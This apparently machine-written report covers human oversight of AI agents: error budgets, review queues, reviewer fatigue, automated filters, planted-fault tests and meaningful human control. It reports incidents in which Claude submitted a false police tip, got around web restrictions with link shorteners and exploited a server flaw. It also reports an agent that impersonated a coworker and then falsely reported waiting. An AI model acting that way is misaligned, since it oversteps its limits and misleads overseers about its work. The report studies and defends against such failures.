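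An error budget could help the retail company decide how much freedom its agent should have. Suppose the company accepts one wrong setting in every 100. The agent changes 90 settings an hour, or 2,160 a day, so the budget allows about 21 wrong settings a day. If the agent exceeds that, staff could return it to a small canary release. This works for frequent mistakes that are easy to repair. It doesn't protect against a rare disaster, because a deleted database would count as only one of the 21 allowed errors. The budget also counts only the mistakes that somebody finds.

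### How large a budget should be

The retail company's agent makes 24 compensable calls an hour. Suppose each is an order for extra server capacity that the company can cancel for a $40 fee. The company lets these orders go through without a hold, so a budget is the main protection.

If a fault makes the agent order a server every six seconds and staff take 30 minutes to notice, it places 300 orders and the company loses $12,000 in fees. If the agent may place only 40 orders an hour, it reaches the limit in four minutes and the company loses $1,600. Reaching the limit also alerts the staff. The software that takes the orders must enforce the limit, because a faulty agent might not follow an instruction to limit its orders.

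A smaller budget would reduce the loss further, but ordinary work would use it up more often. If orders arrive independently at an average of 24 an hour, the choice looks like this:

| Orders allowed per hour | How often normal work needs more | Most a faulty agent could lose before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | More than twice a day | $1,200 |
| 40 | About once every six weeks | $1,600 |
| 50 | Almost never | $2,000 |

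A limit of 40 seems best. It costs at most $400 more than a limit of 30, and staff will rarely see a request to raise it unless something unusual has happened. With a limit of 30, staff would learn within a few days that these requests are nearly always harmless.

Real orders often come in bursts, so the company should check the calculation against its own records. If it expects a rush during a sale, it can approve a higher limit for that day in advance, when people have time to think about it.

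The company also has to decide when the count resets. If it resets on the hour, a faulty agent could place 40 orders just before 10 a.m. and another 40 just after, losing $3,200 in eight minutes. Counting the orders in the previous 60 minutes prevents this. Patient attackers can still exploit any budget that refills by itself. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, when a series of transfers was spread over three budget periods, 72% of its value got through. Adding a longer-term limit would catch some of this, but if it is too tight it will also stop normal work.

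### Who may renew a budget

The agent and the people who benefit from its speed shouldn't be able to renew a budget on their own, because renewing it can cancel its protection. The trading rules are fairly strict about this. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker responsible for the limits has to control them itself, and a customer can't raise its own credit limit during the day. Under the European regulation, only a designated member of staff may switch a system back on after it has disabled itself. Before a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk department has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it. The permission must be temporary, exceptional and specific to that trade.

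At Goldman Sachs, these responsibilities were much less clear. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error made the bank send about 16,000 options orders with the wrong price, according to the SEC (2015). The bank's automatic cut-offs blocked outgoing messages when there were too many, but an employee lifted several of the blocks. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected.

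Staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The bank could have lost $500 million, but it lost about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Few of an agent's mistakes would be covered by exchange rules that allow such corrections.

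The SEC also found a weakness that played no part in this incident. Goldman calculated how much of its overall trading limit it had used only once every 30 minutes, and nothing automatically stopped orders when it exceeded that limit. At the average rate of Knight's losses, a firm would lose about $300 million in half an hour.

Renewal can also become routine, with no real decision involved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2016) concerns customers who wanted to sell borrowed shares, which the bank first had to find for them. Software approved requests until it had used up the bank's inventory, and staff handled the rest. At the peak, staff received more than 20,000 requests a day and approved about 98% of them using a function in the system. Over an eight-hour day, that would be one request every 1.4 seconds. The inventory limit triggered human review, but people couldn't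 have given each request much thought.

A temporary increase can also become permanent unnoticed. Citigroup raised one of its limits on live orders when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic. It never checked whether the higher limit was still suitable, and that limit was among the weak controls in May 2022. An increase should therefore expire automatically, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

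Careless renewal can remove nearly all the benefit of a budget. Suppose the retail company's faulty agent asks for another 40 orders each time it runs out, and staff refuse 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. If each decision is independent, the agent uses about 7.4 budgets on average before someone refuses. At $1,600 per budget, the company loses about $11,800, almost as much as the $12,000 it would have lost with no budget. At a refusal rate of 5%, the average loss rises to $32,000. Staff might become suspicious after several requests in a row, or they might get used to approving them.

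Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest leaving the original limit unchanged when a person approves more, and limiting how many exceptions that person can grant. The software records the approved amount in a separate account so that nobody later mistakes it for ordinary allowance. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 extra effects restored routine work after the burst to 93% of normal and added $75,000 of approved risk. The simulated approver didn't have to judge whether an order was sensible, so these figures don't measure the quality of the decisions.

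For the retail company, a renewal request should list the 40 orders the agent has already placed, what they cost and the reason for requesting more. If all 40 are for the same server, the person reviewing the request can spot the fault quickly. The engineer on duty could approve ten more orders for the next hour, but only once. Any further increase would need approval from a second person who isn't waiting for the agent's work. If neither answers, the agent keeps its existing servers and continues its other tasks but can't order more servers.

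## Running the review queue

Budget-renewal requests, emails waiting for approval and server orders that staff can still cancel all need review, often by the same person. The longer an item waits, the less chance the reviewer has to change the outcome, and waits get long well before the reviewer's day is full.

### How long items wait

The retail company's hypothetical agent produces 120 external effects an hour. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking them all takes four hours of work for every hour the agent runs. Most are restorable changes that staff can reverse later, so the company might review only the 24 compensable effects and the six irreversible ones, which would take 60 minutes of work an hour.

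One reviewer still can't keep up, because effects arrive irregularly. The reviewer sometimes has nothing to do, but can't save that idle time for when five items arrive together. The reviewer has no spare time to catch up afterward, so the backlog tends to grow.

When there is some spare time, the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average wait:

mean time in the queue and under review = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

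If λ items arrive in an hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the share of items that take longer than *t* hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). At two minutes per item, μ is 30.

Suppose the company lets six small compensable effects an hour go through on the agent's budget alone, leaving 24 an hour for the reviewer. The mean time is 1 ÷ (30 − 24) hours, or 10 minutes. If each item has a 15-minute reversal window, *t* is 0.25, and e^(−1.5), or 22%, of items miss the window.

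| Items per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time | Items that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 30 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from 24 items to 28 adds a sixth to the work but triples the time each item takes to get through review. To keep late items down to 5%, the company needs a reviewer who is free 40% of the time, which a manager could easily mistake for overstaffing.

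If an email is waiting for approval, a late review only delays it. But a late review can't prevent an action that the software takes automatically when no reviewer responds in time, or one that has already happened.

The formula assumes that a single reviewer takes items in order of arrival and never takes a break, that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary a lot around their average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time at 24 items an hour would fall from 10 minutes to 6. But an agent's effects probably come in bursts, because one fault can trigger many of them, and bursts make waits longer. Breaks matter even more, because ten minutes off in every hour cuts the reviewer's capacity from 30 items to 25, which raises the mean time at 24 arrivals an hour to roughly an hour. The formula is good enough for a first staffing plan, but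 the company should then measure its own queue.

A second reviewer helps a great deal, because two people sharing one queue could handle all 30 items with a mean time of 2 minutes 40 seconds, and only about 1 item in 500 would take over 15 minutes. The second person could do other work, provided they can drop it when the queue grows. If reviews were cut to 90 seconds an item and stayed just as careful, one reviewer could cover all 30 with a mean time of 6 minutes and 8% late.

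### Which item comes first

Order of arrival is rarely the best order. Suppose a reviewer comes back from a phone call at 10:00 and finds four items waiting.

| Action | Window closes | Expected loss that a timely review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery-date email from a fixed template | 10:02 | $1 |
| Order for an extra server | 10:04 | $6 |
| Hold on a large customer order | 10:06 | $20 |
| New price for a kettle | 10:07 | $10 |

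Each review takes two minutes, so the reviewer can't finish all four in time. If they work by deadline, they check the first three, miss the price and prevent $27 of expected loss. If they work by risk, they prevent $30 by checking the held order and the price, but by then the other two windows have closed or are about to. Reviewing in random order prevents just under $26 on average. The best choice is to skip the email and review the rest by deadline, which prevents $36.

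This suggests that the queue software should sort by deadline when reviewers can get to everything in time, and otherwise drop the items with the least at stake. Sorting by deadline alone lets many trivial, urgent items crowd out an important one, while sorting by risk alone puts a riskier item that can wait until tomorrow ahead of one whose window closes in three minutes.

Some developers already prioritize their code reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 about reviewing code in the age of AI. Of those who answered a question on how they now divide their attention, 40% said they sort their queue by importance or by where they can add the most, and 36% said they judge a change's risk before deciding how closely to read it.

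Ranking items by risk depends on estimating the risk correctly. If an estimate is too low, the item sinks to the bottom of the queue and nobody finds the error. Reviewing a random sample can catch these errors, and the sample should include the 90 restorable changes an hour that the company has decided not to review. Checking two items an hour takes four minutes, and at that rate it would take just over six days to match the shadow trial's standard of 299 checks without a mistake.

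Sampling two changes in 90 finds only about 2% of the mistakes, so it helps estimate how common mistakes are but does little to fix them. The reviewer can therefore leave the samples until the queue is empty. The software should pick the samples, since reviewers may choose easy ones.

### What the reviewer should see

A review bundle is everything the reviewer gets with an item. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for the cloud provider's customers, recommends including a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far.

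In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries when an AI-written pull request deserves a reviewer's time. Respondents didn't reject such changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the change once it was merged. Rahman and colleagues distinguish reviewable changes from correct ones, because a correct change can still take an hour to check if nobody explained it. The answers are opinions, partly about invented scenarios, so they don't establish that meeting these conditions helps reviewers catch more problems.

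For the retail company's order of an extra server, the bundle could look like this.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The change | One more checkout server, making three instead of two |
| The reason | Checkout pages slowed from 0.4 to 2.1 seconds after 9:40, with a link to the log |
| Checks passed | The order is within the hourly budget, and the agent placed no similar order in the past hour |
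| Checks not done | Nobody has tested whether the database is causing the delay |
| Rollback plan | Cancel by 10:15 for a $40 fee, using the button below |
| Owner | The engineer on duty |

The fourth row is easy to leave out because a list of passed checks looks complete without it. The rollback plan needs to include the time after which rollback is no longer possible, since both the reviewer and the software that sorts the queue use it. If an action can't be rolled back, the bundle should state that.

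Ordinary software should fill in the facts from its own logs, and the agent's explanation should appear separately below them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who see a recommendation before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, and suggests having reviewers record a view first. Recording a view takes time, so it makes most sense for the six irreversible effects an hour.

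Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batches, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer sees it all together. The retail company could use the units it already holds together, such as one customer's request. But batches can get too big. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers said they encountered changes that were too large at least half the time. Twelve unrelated refunds should stay separate items, even though approving them all with one click would be quicker.

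The evidence a bundle must contain can also depend on how much the agent may do. Bilal and colleagues propose that each level of autonomy have a contract listing the permitted tools and the evidence, checks and rollback duties that go with them. An agent that only proposes a server order would then need less evidence than one that places the order.

### When nobody answers

AWS warns that an approval step without a time limit can leave an agent stalled indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. Which default is safe depends on the action:

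- A free-text email stays in the outbox. The customer hears later than they should, but nothing false goes out.
- The server order has already gone through, so the software has to choose between keeping it and cancelling it before 10:15. If an unneeded server would cost $300, paying the $40 fee is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above about 13%. Even that ignores the harm of cancelling a server the shop needed.
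- A restart of a stopped checkout server has no safe default, so the software should call a second engineer after a minute or two and keep calling.

The company also needs a rule for when the queue gets too long. With two minutes per item and a 15-minute window, the review of an item that arrives behind seven others finishes after 16 minutes, which is too late. When seven items are waiting, the software should call in the second reviewer or stop the agent from starting new compensable actions. The agent can keep reading logs and preparing drafts.

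If nobody reviews for eight hours overnight while 24 items an hour arrive, the morning reviewer finds 192 waiting. That reviewer has room for six extra items an hour, so clearing the backlog would take 32 hours, and nearly all the windows for changing those actions will have already closed. If the company can't staff the night, it should give the agent less authority after hours, with a smaller budget and outgoing messages held until morning.

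### What reviewing does to reviewers

Review capacity falls as the work wears people down. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails.

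They argue that people who approve one routine request after another stop paying close attention within a single shift. Over months, these reviewers also stop doing the work themselves and lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals as a training signal. In that case, a tired reviewer who approves whatever reads smoothly would teach the agent to write smoothly.

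This is a position paper and contains no new measurements. Its claims about short-term effects have better support than those about long-term skill loss. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, for example, testers refused dangerous commands less often after many prompts. For long-term skill loss, the paper relies more on studies of other kinds of automation and on early results, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from supervising a server agent. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation.

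*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's pull requests with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

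| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. It looks as though people could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful review and met the extra demand by approving the extra pull requests without reading them closely, although a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without commenting.

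The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that human reviewers would have, or the missing human reviews may not have been preventing many reverts. The revert rate also doesn't capture security holes or code that is merely hard to maintain.

Newman and colleagues surveyed reviewers in July and August 2026. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Asked whether review drained them more than before, 56% agreed and 24% disagreed. While 47% said they now fell short of the thorough review they wanted, 19% said this happened less often. Answers about skill loss were mixed. Most felt that review had become less of a chance to mentor colleagues, but how well it helped them understand the code had not clearly changed. One interviewee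 said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies that don't depend on reviewers noticing they are tired, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the job without the agent. Reviewers also shouldn't benefit from approving the work. All of these measures reduce capacity. A single reviewer handling 24 items an hour has no time for a ten-minute break, so a company that wants breaks has to plan for a second reviewer or a shorter list.

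Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and timing each review. Careless review shortens the queue, so a manager who tracks only waiting times could mistake it for an improvement. If the retail company's reviewer starts spending 20 seconds on each item instead of two minutes, the mean time from arrival to decision at 24 items an hour falls from 10 minutes to about 23 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to the measure, so it seems best to use the results for scheduling breaks and not for performance reviews.

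### Letting software review first

An automated first pass can clear the easy items and send people the rest. If it sends them one effect in five, reviewers see 24 of the retail company's 120 effects an hour. AWS recommends filtering out actions that break a clear policy before anyone sees them, so that reviewers spend their time on the ambiguous cases.

At a large enough scale, AI has to do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, the records of what the company's models had done, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. One person spending two minutes on each transcript would need about 8,000 working years to read them all. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading those would still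 have taken one person about 150 working years, so Claude did the second stage of the search.

It is less certain that a first pass makes reviewers' work easier. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because people with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that the workload of open-source maintainers rose after their projects adopted GitHub Copilot's automated reviewer. Contributors sent a burst of additional pull requests in the first month, and bots sent steadily more after that. A company could also add to its reviewer's workload by giving its agent more work as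 soon as the filter frees some of the reviewer's time.

The main objection to a first pass is that people then see only what the filter flags. Suppose 10 effects in 1,000 are wrong and the filter flags nine of them. The reviewer sees nine mistakes and may conclude that the filter is excellent, but the tenth is among roughly 990 effects that nobody will open. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Two models with similar training may well miss the same things. Bhati proposes requiring different kinds of evidence for risky changes, such as security scans and a canary release, and much less evidence for a documentation fix.

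Reviewers may also check less carefully because they assume the software has found the obvious problems. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of developers said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Overreliance was the only major problem with AI review for which the developers offered no strategy.

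A filter can also miss incidents because some transcripts never reach it, and a more accurate judge wouldn't fix that. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The scan had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. The later search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again was a useful test of the filter, but four cases are too few to give a reliable miss rate.

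The retail company can check its filter by adding some of the effects the filter cleared to the random sample. In the example above, two such checks an hour would have an even chance of finding a missed mistake in about two weeks. Staff can get an answer sooner, within a day or so, by inserting 50 harmless fake errors before the filter and counting how many it flags and how many of those the reviewer approves anyway. They should also compare the number of effects that entered the filter with the number in the agent's logs, so that they notice if a whole category is missing.

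### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

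The 81 days are an upper limit on the detection lag, because Anthropic may have found the tip before it contacted the police. Even so, the window for reversing a murder tip is unlikely to last for weeks. If the tip had reached a detective, a correction in October couldn't have recovered the hours spent on it. The sorting of tips at the receiving end limited the harm, and that sorting had nothing to do with Anthropic's oversight.

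Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups unintended actions by Claude into four kinds. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it has identified so far, but this doesn't cover any it has missed.

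It took about seven months to detect the January break-in, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts the whole time. Complete logs speed up detection only if a person or program reads them while there is still time to act.

Besides speeding up review, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This prevents this kind of mistake however long detection takes, but it makes the tests less realistic. The retail company can't cut off access because its agent has to open suppliers' websites. It can hold every form for approval before the agent submits it, as it does with free-text emails.

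## Testing whether people still have control

Holding a form for approval doesn't guarantee control, since the reviewer may approve a bad one, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) warns that written rules and regular inspections can also create an illusion of control if nothing changes as a result. A better test is to cause a problem on purpose and check whether anyone fixes it in time, but the company first has to decide what counts as control.

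### What meaningful human control requires

The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over lethal force, but nobody had defined this precisely enough for an engineer to build it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their definition on a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to change anything. They set two necessary conditions:

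- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the relevant facts. If those were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can seem to meet the tracking condition by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but actually detected snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

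Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. In one of their examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the retail company, a developer might know that the agent misreads foreign date formats but think its emails are the responsibility of the customer service manager, who doesn't know about the problem.

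Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that designers can improve control by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under control in a lane separate from them. Similarly, a 48-hour undo for deletions gives people more control without improving the agent.

Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack still controls the weapon, and a company could fully control an agent that treats customers badly.

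### Whose reasons count

The main criticism of this definition is that "reasons" is too vague. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from the reasons they actually have. Someone may take an umbrella to work because they expect rain, but if it isn't going to rain, they have no good reason to take it. Similarly, a manager may tell an agent to delete a table that the accounts department still needs. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to good reasons rather than to whatever people intend.

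On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, good reasons are the same for everyone. A system that responded to them wouldn't be responding to any particular person's reasons, so tracking reasons couldn't help establish who is responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons can conflict without favouring any single action.

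Defenders of the definition reply that the relevant reasons depend on the setting, so designers must work them out for each system. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) helps by arranging reasons on a scale, from immediate ones such as steering right to distant ones such as getting home safely. Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp's worry about responsibility by tying reasons to roles. A research leader has reasons to protect her students' time because she supervises them, so an agent that handles her mail should respond to those reasons as hers. She writes them down before the agent starts, then revises them after seeing what it does.

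This reply works best when one person has a clear role, and Baum and colleagues don't extend it to several people who share responsibility. If the warehouse manager wants to hold doubtful orders and the customer service manager wants to send them, the theory doesn't settle who should prevail. The company has to choose and record its choice. It can then test whether the agent follows that choice, even if people still disagree about it.

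Baum and colleagues also argue that the person in charge should answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Although nobody had a chance to respond to the harm itself, the person in charge had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. That person therefore owes an explanation, though not necessarily an apology, and may deserve no blame at all.

### Turning the conditions into measurements

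The company can test tracking with pairs of cases that differ in one detail. The agent should decide two refund requests differently if one customer has already received the money, but the same way if only the customers' names differ. The company counts how often the agent gets each kind of pair right. It should also change a rule, such as the refund limit, and measure how long the agent takes to follow the new one.

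To test tracing, the company names an owner for each kind of action and shows that person 20 cases they haven't seen. For each case, the owner predicts what the agent will do, then explains how to reverse the action and how long that remains possible. An owner who gets most of these wrong doesn't understand the agent well enough, regardless of job title. The company should also call owners at unexpected times to see how quickly they answer.

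People's sense of control is also worth measuring, but separately. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measures of behaviour to study drivers of partly automated cars. An owner who feels confident but predicts the agent badly is a particular risk, because they are unlikely to ask for help.

### Planting harmless faults

These tests show whether the agent follows the rules and whether its owners understand it. To find out whether people correct mistakes in time, the company can plant some:

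1. A coordinator prepares faults of every kind the agent could cause and makes them harmless. For example, a wrong email goes to a mailbox that the company owns, and a wrong setting goes on a spare server.
2. The coordinator inserts them where real mistakes would enter, before any filter or alarm. Placing them directly in the review queue would skip part of the test.
3. The faults arrive at unpredictable times, including nights and weekends. Staff know that the company runs such tests, but not when.
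4. The coordinator records when each fault took effect, when someone noticed it, when they decided what to do and when the correction was complete. As in the recovery drill, a correction that destroys a colleague's work counts as a failure.
5. The company counts the faults that staff corrected within the reversal window. It also counts how many harmless actions they blocked or reversed, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

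Here are four invented results. For the held email, the clock starts when it enters the outbox.

| Planted fault | Detect | Decide | Correct | Total | Window | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | 95 min | 5 min | 2 min | 102 min | 24 hours | Yes |
| Wrong date in a held email | 6 min | 2 min | 1 min | 9 min | 15 min | Yes |
| Unneeded server order | 9 min | 5 min | 2 min | 16 min | 15 min | No |
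| Test order wrongly put on hold | 40 min | 25 min | 5 min | 70 min | 60 min | No |

Staff noticed all four faults but corrected only two in time. They need a slightly faster alarm to correct the server order in time. For the order on hold, they spent most of the avoidable delay deciding what to do, perhaps because nobody knew whether the warehouse or customer service should release it. If the company settled that in advance and cut the decision to five minutes, staff would finish with ten minutes to spare.

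Research on failed agents also suggests measuring the time to detect an error separately from the time to correct it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on that evidence. The figures don't predict how well human reviewers would do, because they cover only failed runs and agents did the checking.

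Some faults produce no error message. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The retail company should also plant a fault like this, such as a task that waits for an answer that will never come.

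Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a fault a break, different work or more training. They also propose testing agents with impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether the agents admit they can't do them.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose staff correct all 60 planted faults in time. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, by the same calculation as for the canary release. The result is therefore evidence against a miss rate as high as 5%, but it can't rule out much lower rates.

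| Trials | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 120 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same answer. If the 60 trials cover four kinds of action equally, each kind has only 15, and the company can't rule out an 18% miss rate for any one of them. It should therefore run more trials for the actions that could do the most harm.

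Planting two faults a day would produce 60 trials in a month. A much faster pace would get an answer sooner, but reviewers might start expecting faults and pay more attention than usual.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real mistakes. If all 60 trials use the same fault, they mostly test whether staff recognise that fault, and running them all on one afternoon mostly tests whoever was working. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, because people can only plant mistakes they can imagine. Whenever a real mistake gets through, the company should add a harmless version of it to the test.

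### The full design for the retail company

The table brings together the protections for the retail company's agent. The windows for settings and backups are new assumptions.

| Action | Protection | Time to stop or reverse it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and approved websites | None needed, but the software holds requests to other sites once the agent has read company data | Nothing to reverse | Security engineer |
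| Change a setting | Undo log, notification and a random sample of two an hour | 24 hours, while the old value exists | Engineer on duty |
| Put an order on hold | Notification to the warehouse | Until the next dispatch | Warehouse manager |
| Order server capacity | Shared budget of 40 orders an hour, and the review queue | 15 minutes, for a $40 fee | Engineer on duty |
| Send a delivery date in a fixed template | Hold, then release unless someone objects; approval when nobody is on duty | 15 minutes, before it goes out | Customer service manager |
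| Make a refund or send a free-text email | Approval | Any time before approval | Customer service manager |
| Restart the checkout server | Approval, with a call to a second engineer if the first doesn't answer | Before the restart | Engineer on duty |
| Delete a database table | Confirmed backup that the agent can't reach, otherwise approval | 7 days, while the backup exists | Database administrator |

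New versions of the agent go through a shadow trial and a canary release first. The engineer on duty also has the kill switch. Each owner needs a deputy, because the deadlines still apply when the owner is on holiday.

### Three failures

**A wrong deletion.** At 2 p.m. the agent deletes a product table it has wrongly classified as obsolete. Nobody notices until a sales report fails at 9 a.m. the next day. The database administrator takes an hour to decide what to do and 80 minutes to restore the table. The data is back 21 hours and 20 minutes after the deletion, well within seven days, and the harm is a late report.

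The same deletion could do much more harm if the agent used a stray access token, as PocketOS's agent did, because it would skip the backup and leave no window for undoing it. Only the software that makes the backup should hold a credential for deleting tables, and the company should test this by planting a fault that attempts a deletion without going through that software.

**A slow drift in quality.** Suppose the share of wrong settings rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The reviewer, who samples 336 changes a week, would find about three mistakes a week before the rise and about seven after it. If eight mistakes in a week set off an alarm, there will be a false alarm about once a year. The alarm has only about a one-in-three chance of catching the real rise in any given week, so detection takes nearly three weeks on average. By then the agent has made more than 400 extra wrong changes, and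 the company has deleted the old values for nearly all of them.

The design fails this test. Sampling six changes an hour instead of two would give about a three-in-four chance of detecting the problem in the first week, but it would take 12 minutes of every hour, which is all the spare time the reviewer has, so the queue would grow. The company could instead have software run the same set of test cases through the agent every night. This would reveal a change in the agent, but not in the company's customers or products.

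An average error rate can also hide a harmful pattern. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that declines meetings for a research leader. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of them go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The retail company's agent could similarly hold orders from one region, so someone should compare its decisions across groups of customers. If that person finds a harmful pattern, they have to correct the agent's rules as well as its past decisions, or the pattern will return.

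Suppose the company now runs 20 agents, and a faulty monitor reports that the checkout is overloaded. Every agent orders more servers. If each agent had its own budget of 40 orders, together they could place 800, which would cost $32,000 to cancel. The shared budget stops them at 40 orders, which would cost $1,600 to cancel.

However, at two minutes per order, the reviewer can check only seven of the 40 orders in 15 minutes. They need a way to see that all the orders have the same cause and to cancel them together. They also need evidence that doesn't come from the faulty monitor, such as a test purchase, or they may approve every order because it looks justified. The budget limits the loss in this case, but people regain control only if they can tell that the signal is false. The company should also name an owner for the monitor, because otherwise each agent's owner could reasonably say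 that their agent responded correctly to its data.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says oversight has to be possible while the system operates and should be proportional to its risks, autonomy and context. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

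Baum and colleagues quote several things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

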